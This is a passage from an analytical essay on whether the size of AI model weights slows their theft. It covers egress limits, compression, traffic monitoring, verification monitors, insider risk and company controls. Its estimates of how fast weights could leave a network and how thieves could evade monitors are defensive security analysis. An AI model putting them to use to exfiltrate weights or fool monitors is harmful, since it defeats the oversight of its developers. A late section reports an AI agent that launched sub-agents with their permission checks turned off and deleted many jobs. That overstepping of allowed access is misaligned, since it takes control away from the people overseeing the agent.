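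Much of that improvement had little to do with Opus. As a control, Rinberg and colleagues had Haiku answer its own questions. On grade-school word problems, Haiku fixed 19 percent of its mistakes this way and 23 percent with Opus's help. On the AIME, a mathematics competition, it fixed 11 percent alone and 7 percent with Opus's help. In nearly a third of the successful cases, Opus had answered yes to every question, so checking the work was enough to expose the mistake. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small, inconsistent gains.

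When the questions fail, the developer has to send a rewritten answer or the full text, and those answers soon account for most of the traffic. If a fifth of all answers needed a short rewrite, the rewrites alone would total about 8 GB a day, twice the highest figure in the last row.

Lossless compression looks much closer to practical use. It would turn a delay of 19 hours into about a week without changing the text customers receive. The developer would need computing power to run a second model over every token on both sides of the boundary. The two copies of that model must also produce identical probabilities, because one mismatch can garble everything that follows. Different chips, or the same chip handling a different batch of requests, can produce slightly different probabilities.

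Compression lets the developer choose a lower limit, and that limit holds even if the compression software isn't secure. An attacker who controls the inference server can stop compressing the text, but the connection still carries no more data than before, so the only result is that customers' answers stop arriving.

### RAND's 5 percent

RAND's proposal for SL4 bases the limit on the size of the weights and requires the developer to work within it. Each year, all the network connections out of a protected zone may together carry only a small fraction of the weights' size, such as 5 percent. RAND says that setting the threshold more accurately will require more research.

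At 5 percent a year, a full copy takes 20 years. A copy 32 times smaller takes

$$\frac{1/32}{0.05} = 0.625 \text{ years},$$

or seven and a half months. That is a long time to stay hidden in a network while using up its entire allowance, but it is within reach of a patient state.

The result changes a lot with the size the developer uses, because the same model can have several sizes. RAND suggested a tenfold discount for researchers' limits at SL3, and the last row of this table also applies it to the SL4 limit.

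| Size used for Kimi K3 | 5 percent of it per year | Minimum time, 800 GB copy | Minimum time, 175 GB copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 TB (16 bits per weight) | 280 GB | 2.9 years | 7.5 months |
| 1.56 TB (published file) | 78 GB | 10 years | 2.2 years |
| 560 GB (a tenth of the 16-bit size) | 28 GB | 29 years | 6.3 years |

In theory, the developer can easily fix the weakness that the 32-fold copy exposes. If it calculates its 5 percent from a pessimistic estimate of the effective size, theft would again take years.

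Customer traffic is the harder problem. Even the loosest limit in the table, 280 GB a year, allows only 767 MB a day. A data center that sends out 1 TB of text a day sends about 1,300 times that much. Lossless compression to a tenth of its size would still leave the traffic at 130 times the limit, and short rewrites would leave it at about 50 times. Only the best compression ratio for yes-or-no questions would bring it under the limit, and that method fails on most hard problems. A developer could in principle spread the traffic over hundreds of separate zones, each with its own complete copy of the weights, but it would then have hundreds of copies to guard.

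A limit of 767 megabytes a day is generous for a model that only the developer's staff use. It allows roughly 380 million tokens a day, or more than 50,000 words for each of 5,000 employees.

This difference may explain what RAND describes as a "heated debate" among the experts it interviewed over limiting the output of systems that can reach the weights. Some thought limits would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would hardly restrict legitimate use. Others thought they wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate use. RAND doesn't say what kind of system each side had in mind. Someone picturing a research cluster and someone picturing a popular chatbot could do the same division and still disagree about how much a limit would harm legitimate use.

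They could disagree about effectiveness for a different reason. The limit depends on an accurate estimate of the model's effective size, and in 2024 there was little evidence on how far a thief could shrink a model. RAND itself warned that the approach might "cease to be tenable" if much smaller models became dangerous.

### A network without customers

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the newest detailed guidance, avoids the conflict by excluding the public. It is the first draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies on defenses against the most capable states. The people thanked in the draft include senior security officers at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former one at Google DeepMind, though it includes a note that being thanked doesn't imply endorsement.

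The draft is written as additions to a catalog of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. The relevant control, SC-7(10), is about preventing exfiltration. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated zones inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Hardware would cap the flow of data out of each enclave, so the cap would hold "even if attempts go undetected". They leave the limit to each organization, which is to choose one that makes theft take unacceptably long, given the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

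They add that this depends on the models being "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and that organizations need other controls where they aren't. By the estimates above, a busy public service in 2026 doesn't meet that condition, but the draft's approach doesn't depend on it doing so, since nothing on the SL5 network is open to the public. The draft is mainly intended for a company close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them.

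Internal use can produce a lot of data too, especially when AI systems run experiments around the clock. The draft suggests several ways to limit how much data leaves the enclave. Systems that need large amounts of data can move into the enclave, so their traffic stays inside. Software inside can remove the model's reasoning from its answers, combine results, or extract only the facts that someone outside needs. The most capable model can also plan an experiment and leave less capable models outside the enclave to carry it out. This resembles the yes-or-no questions in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, in that a more capable model sends a small amount of advice and less capable models do most of the work.

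If a company works this way, size becomes a serious obstacle to a remote attacker. RAND makes a similar exception in its SL5 benchmark, which calls for complete network isolation of the weights "except for production use". But a company that also sells the model has to run copies where customers can reach them. A thief will target those copies, and there the limit will delay the theft by days at best unless the company has compressed its traffic or split it among many well-separated sites.

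Tight limits also interfere with the developer's own transfers. The developer has to move new weights from where the model is trained to where it will run, and training one model across several data centers requires exchanging huge amounts of data between them. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each enclave to a single building and forbid direct network links between enclaves. Anything too large for the limit would travel on encrypted drives. They concede that this might make training across distant sites infeasible, and suggest, speculatively, that sites could instead synchronize once a day by exchanging drives. Rules meant to prevent theft over the network would then give some employees a routine reason to carry storage devices out of the building.

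## Would a large transfer be noticed in time?

An egress limit lengthens a theft but doesn't stop it. Somebody, or some piece of software, still has to notice the transfer and cut it off before the last of the weights leave. If noticing takes $D$ days, responding takes $R$ days and the transfer takes $T$ days, the developer keeps the model only when

$$D + R < T.$$

The size of the weights raises $T$. It may also lower $D$, since a bigger transfer is easier to see, but that depends on the rest of the traffic.

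### Telling a theft from a busy day

Anomaly detection software raises an alarm when activity differs greatly from normal. Theft is hard to detect this way in an office, because staff constantly make large transfers to unfamiliar addresses when they hold video calls, upload files to outside services and back up their laptops. An inference server only receives requests and returns answers in a known format, and Brown and colleagues argue that this makes even simple inspection of its traffic useful. Rinberg and colleagues, in their work on verifying model outputs, count this predictability as one of the defender's two main advantages, along with the size of the weights.

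The amount of traffic is harder to predict than its form. Brown and colleagues warn that demand on these servers varies so much that a thief's activity could look like normal variation. Studies of real traffic partly support this. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6.1 billion requests to a commercial platform that runs thousands of models. Traffic followed the time of day and the day of the week, which a detector can learn. But it also rose for months and then fell, and busy periods for individual models tended to persist. In four smaller traffic datasets, *Prism* (2025) found that a model's traffic at a given hour was almost useless for predicting its traffic at the same hour the next day.

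Requests also come in sharp bursts. In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the busiest 5 percent of seconds carried between 9.5 and 18 percent of an hour's requests, depending on the type of model. Bursts that last seconds are little help to a thief who needs hours, but uncertainty about the daily total is more useful. Suppose a data center normally sends out 1 TB a day and the developer tolerates days that run 20 percent over the forecast. A thief could then add 200 GB a day without setting off an alarm and finish an 800 GB copy in four days. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the same copy would take 16 days.

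A large transfer is also harder to notice at a large service than at a small one. The platform that Nixon and colleagues studied produced 2.5 trillion tokens of output in the year, which is about 10 TB of plain text, or 28 GB a day. A thief who sent out 800 GB in one day would be sending about thirty times the platform's daily text output. At a data center that sends out 10 TB a day, the same theft would add 8 percent to outbound traffic.

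Forecasting each customer separately would narrow the margin. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the bursts in traffic from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba to a few large clients, while most other clients behaved steadily. A developer could study the large clients' usage patterns or ask the clients about them.

Rinberg and colleagues also recommend a rule that every message leaving an inference server must match a request that came in. This would stop a thief from opening a connection and sending the file through it. But a compromised server can still hide stolen data in ordinary-looking answers sent to the thief's own accounts with the service. Filters for strange text catch only crude attempts to hide data this way.

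### Three speeds of theft

Rinberg and colleagues sort thefts by how much time they leave for a response.

A fast theft is over before any person can act. For example, an attacker who has taken over 10,000 servers could leak a ten-thousandth of the weights from each, which is 80 MB per server for an 800 GB copy. The only useful defenses are those already in place, such as an egress limit or software that cuts the connection automatically.

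A theft at intermediate speed takes days or weeks. An alarm is useful in this case because staff have time to investigate and shut the attacker out.

A slow theft takes months or years, and the model may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

A working detector pushes thieves to send data slowly enough to avoid detection, because a faster transfer might set off an alarm. What counts as fast depends on how long the defender takes to respond. If a company needs two months to contain an intrusion, a six-week theft is effectively fast because it finishes before the company can stop it.

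### How long detection takes in practice

Security companies' annual figures on detection times are not encouraging. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the firm's investigations during 2025, gives a median of 14 days between a break-in and its discovery, up from 11 the year before. Spies and insiders in particular aimed to stay hidden for long periods, partly by using unmonitored devices. Positive Technologies' summary of the study, *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), says the delay can reach four months in espionage cases.

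IBM's annual survey gives a much longer average of 247 days, which SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) splits into 183 days to identify a breach and 64 to contain it. The two studies cover different incidents, and an average gives long cases more weight than a median does.

Attackers can be much quicker. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft within 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier (KBI.Media, *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*, 2026).

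These figures cover organizations of all kinds, and a leading AI company presumably watches its inference servers more closely than a typical firm watches its network. The count also starts at the break-in, so it includes time the attacker spent looking around before taking anything. But the data leave out undiscovered intrusions, which makes detection look quicker than it is.

Under an egress limit of 1 TB a day, copying 800 GB takes 19 hours, and lossless compression of customers' text extends that to about eight days. Both are shorter than the median of 14 days. Even if that median is only a rough guide, a developer that relies on such a limit has to detect intrusions considerably faster than the average victim.

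### Brown and colleagues' model

Brown and colleagues put transfer time and detection into one small model. Their thief controls an inference server and a large number of customer accounts, and hides the weights in the answers to those accounts. The transfer takes

$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

days, where $M$ is the size of the model, $c$ the fraction that remains after compression, $E$ the amount of data each account receives per day, $N$ the number of accounts, and $s$ the share of each answer that can carry stolen data. If the developer has the same chance $p$ of noticing on each day, the thief escapes notice with probability

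$$(1-p)^T.$$

The text-only estimate assumes that each account receives ten pages a day, or 30 kilobytes. The thief has 200,000 accounts, 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million users, and can use a tenth of each answer, which comes to 600 MB a day. The model is GPT-4, with an estimated size of 3.6 TB, and $p$ is 0.1 percent.

At that rate, stealing the full model takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years, and the thief has a 0.25 percent chance of escaping notice. Stealing a copy 32 times smaller takes 188 days, and the chance rises to 83 percent. Brown and colleagues conclude that compression makes an otherwise hopeless theft promising. In the image case, each account also receives one 1.5 MB picture a day, which multiplies the traffic by 51.

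The table also covers a higher chance of detection and a 506 GB copy. A stolen copy of that size, at 2.25 bits per weight, would probably still work well.

| Accounts receive | Size of copy | Days to send | Escapes notice, $p$ = 0.1% | Escapes notice, $p$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3.6 TB | 6,000 | 0.25% | Practically never |
| Text | 506 GB | 844 | 43% | 0.02% |
| Text | 113 GB | 188 | 83% | 15% |
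| Text and images | 3.6 TB | 118 | 89% | 31% |
| Text and images | 506 GB | 16.5 | 98% | 85% |
| Text and images | 113 GB | 3.7 | 99.6% | 96% |

For a text service, the answer depends heavily on $p$, which is a guess. Brown and colleagues call it "highly situational" and reason that attackers would adjust their activity to keep it low. If the chance of detection were 0.1 percent a day, half of all thefts would go unnoticed for almost two years. Mandiant's median of 14 days implies a daily chance of about 4.8 percent, at which even a theft of the 113 GB copy would go undetected only about once in 11,000 attempts. If the median were four months, the top of the range for espionage, the daily chance would be about 0.6 percent and the same theft would go undetected a third of the time.

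Pictures change the result far more than any plausible $p$ does. When $p$ is 4.8 percent a day, a thief who needs 3.7 days still escapes detection 83 percent of the time. With half an hour of speech per user per day, the uncompressed 3.6 TB would leave in under six days, and with half an hour of video, in less than four hours.

The number of accounts matters just as much, and a developer can partly control it. If identity checks limited the thief to 2,000 accounts instead of 200,000, the 188 days would become 51 years.

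### What a constant daily chance leaves out

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that $p$ stays the same however fast the thief works. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that heavier activity might be easier to detect. Under their formula, a thief should always send data as fast as possible, because every extra day is another chance to get caught and sending faster doesn't raise $p$.

Suppose instead that the daily chance of detection is proportional to the amount sent per day, $r$, so that $p = kr$ for some constant $k$. Sending a copy of size $S$ takes $S/r$ days, and the chance of escape becomes

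$$(1-kr)^{S/r} \approx e^{-kS}.$$

The transfer speed cancels out, so only the size of the copy matters. Compression still helps the thief. With $k$ set to match the text case, the thief still escapes 0.25 percent of the time with the full model and 83 percent of the time with the smallest copy. Using pictures no longer helps, because the amount sent per day and the daily risk both rise by a factor of 51.

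Which version is closer to the truth depends on what the monitoring measures. A detector that measures the thief's share of all traffic would work equally well in the text and image cases, since the stolen data makes up 0.02 percent of the total in both, and Brown and colleagues' figures would hold. A detector that compares bytes per account or per server against a fixed threshold would be much better at catching the image thief.

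The formula also treats the chance of detection each day as independent, but a detector that missed a method of theft on Monday will probably miss it on Tuesday as well. Say there is a 20 percent chance that the developer's monitoring cannot recognize the method at all, and otherwise a 1 percent chance per day of catching it. A theft that lasts 188 days then succeeds 32 percent of the time instead of 15 percent. One that lasts 6,000 days succeeds 20 percent of the time, rather than practically never as in the original formula, because larger weights only delay a theft that the monitoring cannot recognize.

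Finally, the model counts a theft as a failure as soon as anyone notices it. If the developer needs $R$ more days to stop the transfer, the thief has to stay hidden only until $R$ days before the end, and the chance of success rises to

$$(1-p)^{T-R}.$$

If containment takes 64 days, IBM's average, and $p$ is 1 percent, the 188-day theft succeeds 29 percent of the time. The 3.7-day theft always succeeds, because even an alarm on the first day would come too late.

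An AI company could in principle disconnect a data center in minutes, but the decision is difficult because it cuts off paying customers. Nobody will readily do that based on an alert from a detector that has raised false alarms before. Fewer false alarms would therefore not only reduce inconvenience but also speed up the response.

### Checking answers against a second run

Rinberg and colleagues propose a more exact test than measuring traffic volume. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the developer records the seed, a separate trusted machine can run the same model on the same request and should produce the same answer. An answer that carries hidden data has to differ somewhere from the trusted machine's answer.

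In this design, the server that handles customers' requests logs each request, answer and seed. An isolated verification server then reruns a random sample. Checking an answer takes less machine time than producing it, because the server can check all the tokens of a finished answer in one pass instead of generating them one at a time.

The comparison is imperfect because the slight rounding differences in probabilities that complicate lossless compression can also make two honest runs disagree. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, these differences left the next token undetermined at only about 2 percent of positions. A thief who wants to avoid notice has to stay within that variation.

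They measured how much room it leaves on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the text's capacity to carry information, so the theft would take more than 200 times as long. The 800 GB copy that takes 19 hours under a limit of 1 TB a day would take about 160 days. The 0.5 percent figure is an upper limit for any thief, so a real one would probably send less.

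This slowdown doesn't multiply with the gain from compressing customers' text. The check limits how much hidden information each token can carry, and that limit stays the same however compactly the developer encodes the token. Verification combined with compressing the text to a tenth of its size would still give about 160 days, not 1,600.

Sampling also helps the developer. If 1 percent of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one. Brown and colleagues' thief has 0.2 percent of the accounts, so a sample of about 2,300 would give the same chance if all accounts send equal numbers of requests. Recognizing such an answer is harder than sampling it, because a single odd token doesn't prove that the answer carries hidden data.

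### The false-alarm rate

Rinberg and colleagues give two different figures for how often their check flags honest text. The abstract gives a rate below $10^{-2}$, or 1 percent, but the list of contributions gives $10^{-2}$ percent, which is a hundred times lower. Their plots show the rate in percent, so they probably intended the lower figure.

Both figures are per token. If flags occur independently, the chance of at least one false flag in an honest answer of 500 tokens is over 99 percent at the higher rate and about 5 percent at the lower. At 2 bytes per token, a data center that sends out 1 TB of text a day sends about 500 billion tokens. Even at the lower rate, checking all of them would produce about 50 million false flags a day.

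A later experiment also supports the lower figure. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) ran the check on harmless answers from four open models. The check raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. For the smallest Llama model, 98.4 percent of the harmless sequences set off the alarm. Each sequence consisted of 250 answers drawn at random, with replacement, from the same pool of 250, so the result implies that about four answers in the pool contained a flagged token. If the check had flagged 1 percent of tokens, more than 200 answers would have contained one.

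The lower rate is still far too high to treat each flag as an emergency. On the other three models, the method flagged almost every harmless sequence. This was a harsh use of the method, since Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how a company should combine flags across answers, customers or machines. They suggest starting with mild measures, such as slowing down the accounts or servers involved, then isolating machines and questioning customers if the pattern continues. A company could also hold each answer until it passes the check and generate a new one if it fails. That would work even against a fast theft, but the company would have to check every answer and customers would have to wait.

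### Adding up weak evidence

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set out to combine the evidence properly. For each answer, their monitor notes whether it differs from the trusted rerun in a way that rounding is unlikely to explain. From a period of traffic known to be harmless, they estimate an upper bound $q$ on how often this happens innocently. The monitor then keeps a running score that starts at 1, and after each answer it multiplies the score by

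$$1 + \lambda(A - q),$$

where $A$ is 1 for a suspicious answer and 0 for a clean one. The number $\lambda$ works like the size of a bet, and the monitor chooses it from earlier answers only. If $q$ were 10 percent and the bet were at its maximum, a suspicious answer would multiply the score by 5.5 and a clean one would halve it.

On harmless traffic, the score doesn't grow on average. By a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance of its ever reaching 200 is therefore at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raise the alarm at 200. They allow another 0.5 percent for the possibility that the estimate of $q$ is wrong, so the chance of even one false alarm over the life of the system is at most 1 percent. The actual monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different standard for what counts as suspicious.

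The monitor was tested against two attackers. The first had no access to the seed, so it could not predict what the rerun would produce. The monitor caught this attacker in every one of 1,000 simulated sequences on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers and with no false alarms. By then the attacker had sent less than 100 bytes. Even if the developer checked only one answer in a million, the monitor would detect this kind of theft after roughly 100 MB, a tiny part of any useful copy. This is the best case for the argument that size protects weights, because the thief has to send trillions of bits and the evidence of theft is overwhelming after a few hundred.

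The case is idealized because every answer in those sequences carried stolen data. If a thief used only a few accounts, answers carrying stolen data would make up a small share of a general sample, and the developer would have to group the answers correctly to detect them.

The other attacker knew the seed, so it could stay close to the natural variation. It sent less data per token and was much harder to catch. On two of the models, the monitor caught it every time at the highest of three speeds. On the other two, the monitor caught it in at most 1.7 percent of sequences at any speed. Those two are mixtures of experts, like most of the largest models, and their honest runs differed from each other more often. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the design caused the lower detection rate.

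On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker sent about 0.03 bits per token without setting off the alarm. If the attacker used every answer from a data center that produces 500 billion tokens a day, an 800 GB copy would take 14 months at that rate. A 175 GB copy, if one that small worked, would take three months. Both are slow thefts in Rinberg and colleagues' terms, and longer monitoring might catch them. The test sequences ended after 250 answers, and the researchers had calibrated the final rates on only 125. A company could calibrate on millions, which would give a tighter $q$ and make a small excess easier to detect.

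Real traffic would make monitoring harder in other ways. The experiments ran small open models on one request at a time. A busy server processes many requests together, which adds to the rounding differences. The guarantee also holds only while the model, hardware, software and mix of requests stay as they were during calibration. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the typical answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100 within a year, and the most popular models changed. A developer would have to recalibrate often and be sure each time that no thief was already on the server, because calibrating during a theft would make the theft part of the monitor's baseline for normal traffic.

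Both groups also assume that the attacker cannot touch the trusted machine. Rinberg and colleagues further assume that the logs are complete and that data leaves only through the answers. Like Brown and colleagues' model, this work covers only theft over the server's connection, so we can't use these numbers to compare a remote attacker's chances with an insider's. The formula $(1-p)^T$ doesn't fit someone who carries out a drive, because the main risk comes at a few moments, such as connecting the drive and walking past the guard, rather than building up daily. Checking customers' answers also wouldn't detect an employee copying the weights from one internal machine to another.

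## Does size hold back an insider working over the network?

An employee sending the weights to a computer outside the company faces the same egress limits as a hacker, because a valid login doesn't speed up the transfer. An insider who has digital access but can't carry hardware out therefore needs some other advantage, such as a legitimate reason to open the weights, knowledge of what ordinary traffic looks like, or the authority to send whole copies to other sites.

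### Cover and inside knowledge

A researcher who studies a model's internals may read the weights every day without alarming anyone. But stealing the weights also requires sending them out, and no researcher's ordinary work involves uploading a terabyte to an outside address.

The researcher may be able to first move a copy to another company network with a looser limit. RAND's SL2 allows the whole development team access and permits untracked copies on other internal servers, as long as each copy has the same protections. SL3, the level meant to stop insiders, restricts the weights to a few centrally managed places and bars employees from making their own copies.

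An employee who knows what normal traffic looks like can copy the weights faster. Suppose again that an alarm tolerates an extra 200 GB a day. An employee who knows this can finish an 800 GB copy in four days, while a hacker who doesn't might risk only 50 GB a day and need 16 days. The advantage shrinks if the egress limit leaves little spare capacity. RAND also wants people to inspect a random sample of the traffic to and from the weights, which no employee could predict.

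A remote attacker can acquire some of an insider's advantages. Taking over an employee's account gives the attacker that employee's permissions and an apparent reason to be on the network, and a patient intruder can learn how the monitoring works by reading internal documents. Colleagues' trust is harder to gain, though a message from the right account may be enough to exploit it.

### Copies the company makes itself

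Authority to send whole copies helps an insider much more. A developer that releases a model has to put the weights in every data center that will run it. Under an output limit of 1 percent of the model's size per year, close to RAND's example for researchers at SL3, sending one full copy would take 100 years. The developer needs a separate route for its own transfers, either a fast link or encrypted drives. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can send 800 GB in about a minute, so size does not hold back an insider who is authorized to use one.

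A popular model needs many such transfers. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), customers could use Claude Opus 4.6 directly through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A version of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 for national security work also ran in Amazon's separate clouds for secret and top secret material.

An employee who arranges these transfers might send a copy to the wrong place or request one more than the company needs. To address both risks, RAND's SL3 rules require several people to approve each full copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The company must also fix the number of copies in advance, record each transfer and keep every copy inside its access control system, so that an extra copy would stand out against the approved list.

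Encryption also helps. RAND calls for encrypting the weights even at SL1, and from SL2 it also calls for keeping the keys in a dedicated management system. If no single employee can both route a copy and release its key, an employee who diverts a copy can't decrypt it alone.

These rules offer less protection against the people at the destination. The blog post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's weights are at most as secure as its computing providers. That upper limit is hard to dispute, since the provider controls the building and the machines, but it isn't necessarily low. A provider may control its staff strictly, and a developer can add protections that don't rely on those staff.

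At SL3, RAND would let no third-party service access the weights. Whether a model sold through another company's cloud can meet that rule depends on whether that company's engineers could read the weights on the machines they run. If they could, they would be insiders with digital access who don't work for the developer, and the developer's approval rules might not cover them. The number of such people probably grows with each new provider. In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic expected theft to become harder to prevent, partly because new computing capacity was coming from providers with uneven security, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

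### What a second approval is worth

Multi-party authorization forces a dishonest employee to find an accomplice or fool a colleague. Nevo's illustration, in which a company is 98 percent sure of each employee, gives a rough idea of how much this helps. RAND would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights. The chance that at least one of the 20 is a willing thief is 33 percent. The chance that at least two are is

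$$1 - 0.98^{20} - 20 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{19} \approx 0.06,$$

or 6 percent. With 50 people it would be 26 percent. The two thieves would also have to find each other, and approaching the wrong colleague could end the plot.

However, an insider may only need a careless approver. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asks employees for approval before it runs certain commands, and Anthropic found that their reviews seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. Anthropic thought this was probably because nearly every command is harmless, so people stop being cautious. A request to copy the weights is more serious and should get more attention, but only if such requests are rare. If researchers need approval ten times a day, their colleagues will soon approve requests without reading them.

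RAND also applies the two-person rule to changes in sensitive code, and insists that nobody be able to bypass it, for example by forcing a change through. Without these safeguards, an engineer who maintains the software that enforces an egress limit could raise the limit alone.

### RAND's rules for researchers

Most people who work with a model never need to copy it. At SL3, RAND therefore recommends denying even authorized users direct read access to the weights and giving them a choice of restricted interfaces instead.

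The narrowest kind of interface to the weights offers only functions that the security team has checked. For a public service, the function takes in text and returns text. Researchers who train the model can send in data and receive the results of its final layer, or send in corrections and receive the corresponding corrections for the inputs. The team has to check thoroughly, because someone could copy all the weights by repeatedly running a seemingly harmless function that returns one at a time.

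Someone can use a model without being able to read its weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an April 2026 incident in which contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. They could use the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but they did not gain access to any weights.

For research that needs more freedom, the second interface lets researchers run any code on the weights, inside an environment that restricts how much data comes out. RAND's example is a server that returns 400 kilobytes an hour. RAND equates this with about 100 bits per second, but it is about 111 bytes, or 890 bits, per second. RAND also suggests giving each researcher a quota of 1 GB a month and capping the number of accounts, for example at 50.

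The third option is an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. Researchers there can do anything with the weights. This rules out theft over a network, so a person could steal only what they can smuggle out of the room.

The table shows how long it takes to remove different amounts of data from the second kind of environment. The last column is based on the 100 people RAND would allow to have this sort of access.

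| Data to remove | Server at 400 KB an hour | One researcher at 1 GB a month | 50 researchers | 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 285 years | 83 years | 20 months | 10 months |
| 800 GB | 228 years | 67 years | 16 months | 8 months |
| 100 GB | 29 years | 8 years | 2 months | 1 month |

Size is an extremely effective barrier against a single dishonest researcher working over the network. One person would need eight years to steal even the smallest amount in the table, a tenth of a terabyte. That amount is in line with RAND's advice to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory.

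The quotas look much weaker when they are added together. Fifty researchers could remove 600 GB a year, or 60 percent of a 1 TB model. RAND's example of a safe total is less than 1 percent a year, and one researcher using a full quota would exceed that by removing 12 GB. To keep 50 accounts within 1 percent, the company would have to cut each quota to about 17 MB a month.

A conspiracy of 50 researchers is very unlikely, but a remote attacker who breaks into the company's login system can use all 50 accounts without persuading anybody. Individual quotas therefore protect better against a disloyal employee than against a hacker. If a single limit on the whole environment let out only 1 percent of a 1 TB model a year, stealing 800 GB would take 80 years however many accounts the thief controlled.

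The two-month figure also assumes that a copy compressed to 100 GB would still work, which is plausible if the 1 TB model uses 16 bits per weight but not if it already uses 4.

An employee has one advantage over a hacker, who has to compress the weights unnoticed. In RAND's second environment, a researcher can do this openly, because they have permission to run any code on the weights and compressing models is a normal research topic.

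A thief who needs a year or more also risks the developer changing the weights before the theft is finished. Brown and colleagues tested a defense in which the developer regularly transforms the weights so that the model behaves exactly as before but pieces taken at different times no longer fit together. They found that a thief could largely undo the transformation. After realigning one layer of a small model, they needed only tens of training steps to make that layer useful again inside another model. Relearning the whole model this way seemed much harder, so the defense might still slow a thief who has to collect the weights in small pieces.

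### How many people should have access

RAND's SL3 sets a separate limit on the number of people with each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run any code in the capped environment, up to 50 may use the isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Access expires unless it is renewed, so someone planning a 16-month theft would have to justify their access several times.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the company cuts that number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that restricted interfaces ease the conflict, because they let more people work with the model while reducing how many can read its weights.

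The arithmetic supports RAND's answer. If a company is 98 percent sure that each of 100 people wouldn't steal the weights, the chance that at least one would is 87 percent. That is alarming if all 100 can read and send the weights freely, but a thief who can remove only 1 GB a month would need most of a lifetime. The experts who wanted very few people to have access have the strongest case when it comes to people who can make copies or change the limits, because one such person can do as much damage as hundreds of ordinary researchers.

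Restricted interfaces are hard to introduce. RAND acknowledges that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging and studying a model's internals, fail all of its rules because they need full access to the weights. A company has to rebuild those tools, move the work to an isolated room, or grant exceptions that give some people back the read access the rules were meant to remove.

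### Anthropic's controls and their scope

In February 2026, Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its weights, including egress limits. The other nine hinder an authorized employee and an impostor to different degrees, as the table shows.

| Control | Authorized employee | Hacker with the employee's password |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Full effect | Full effect |
| Blocks on storing weights outside the company's protected systems | Full effect | Full effect |
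| A second employee's approval for access | Needs an accomplice or a careless colleague | Also has to pass for the employee |
| Only approved software on staff devices | Blocks unapproved tools | Blocks most malware |
| Approved devices, hardware login keys and approved network locations | Little effect | Has to take over the employee's own machine |
| Hourly login for privileged cloud accounts | Little effect | Stolen access soon expires |
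| Separation of sensitive networks | Little effect if the job is on the sensitive side | Slows movement from other systems |
| Central monitoring with anomaly detection | Weaker, because the employee knows what looks normal | Stronger |

Several of these controls do almost nothing to stop an insider who logs in as usual from an approved computer, so adding them makes hacking harder but has little effect on insider theft. Egress limits and storage blocks apply equally to hackers and insiders, and they are the controls that rely most on the size of the weights.

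Monitoring can also miss insiders because it doesn't cover everything they do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor automatically monitored. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and the company found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nothing suggests that anyone was trying to steal the weights, but an egress limit on those machines would have restricted how much data could leave even without monitoring.

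Anthropic doesn't promise that its controls would stop nearly all the insiders this section discusses. It applies a set of protections called ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, to its most capable models, and it excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers those protections should stop. It defines them by access rather than skill, as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The protections are still meant to stop most criminals and employees without such access, such as someone in sales.

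Anthropic also excludes state programs that target it specifically, including by recruiting its staff, and about ten other groups with resources like a state's. Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had already designed ASL-3 for thieves who don't work for states. It left state-level thieves to a future ASL-4, the minimum it would require for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. The company has since dropped its fixed lists of required controls as "overly rigid", so the ten controls describe its current practice, which it can change.

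An excluded insider could still fail, because the egress limits and the second approval apply to employees who can request access. The exclusion means only that Anthropic doesn't claim these controls are enough. Anthropic has also withheld part of the approval rule from its public description.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the same ten controls and the same exclusions as before, with caveats on six of the controls redacted. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. Its admission that its own protections fall short is credible, but it knows its competitors' systems far less well than its own and has an interest in saying that none of them does better.

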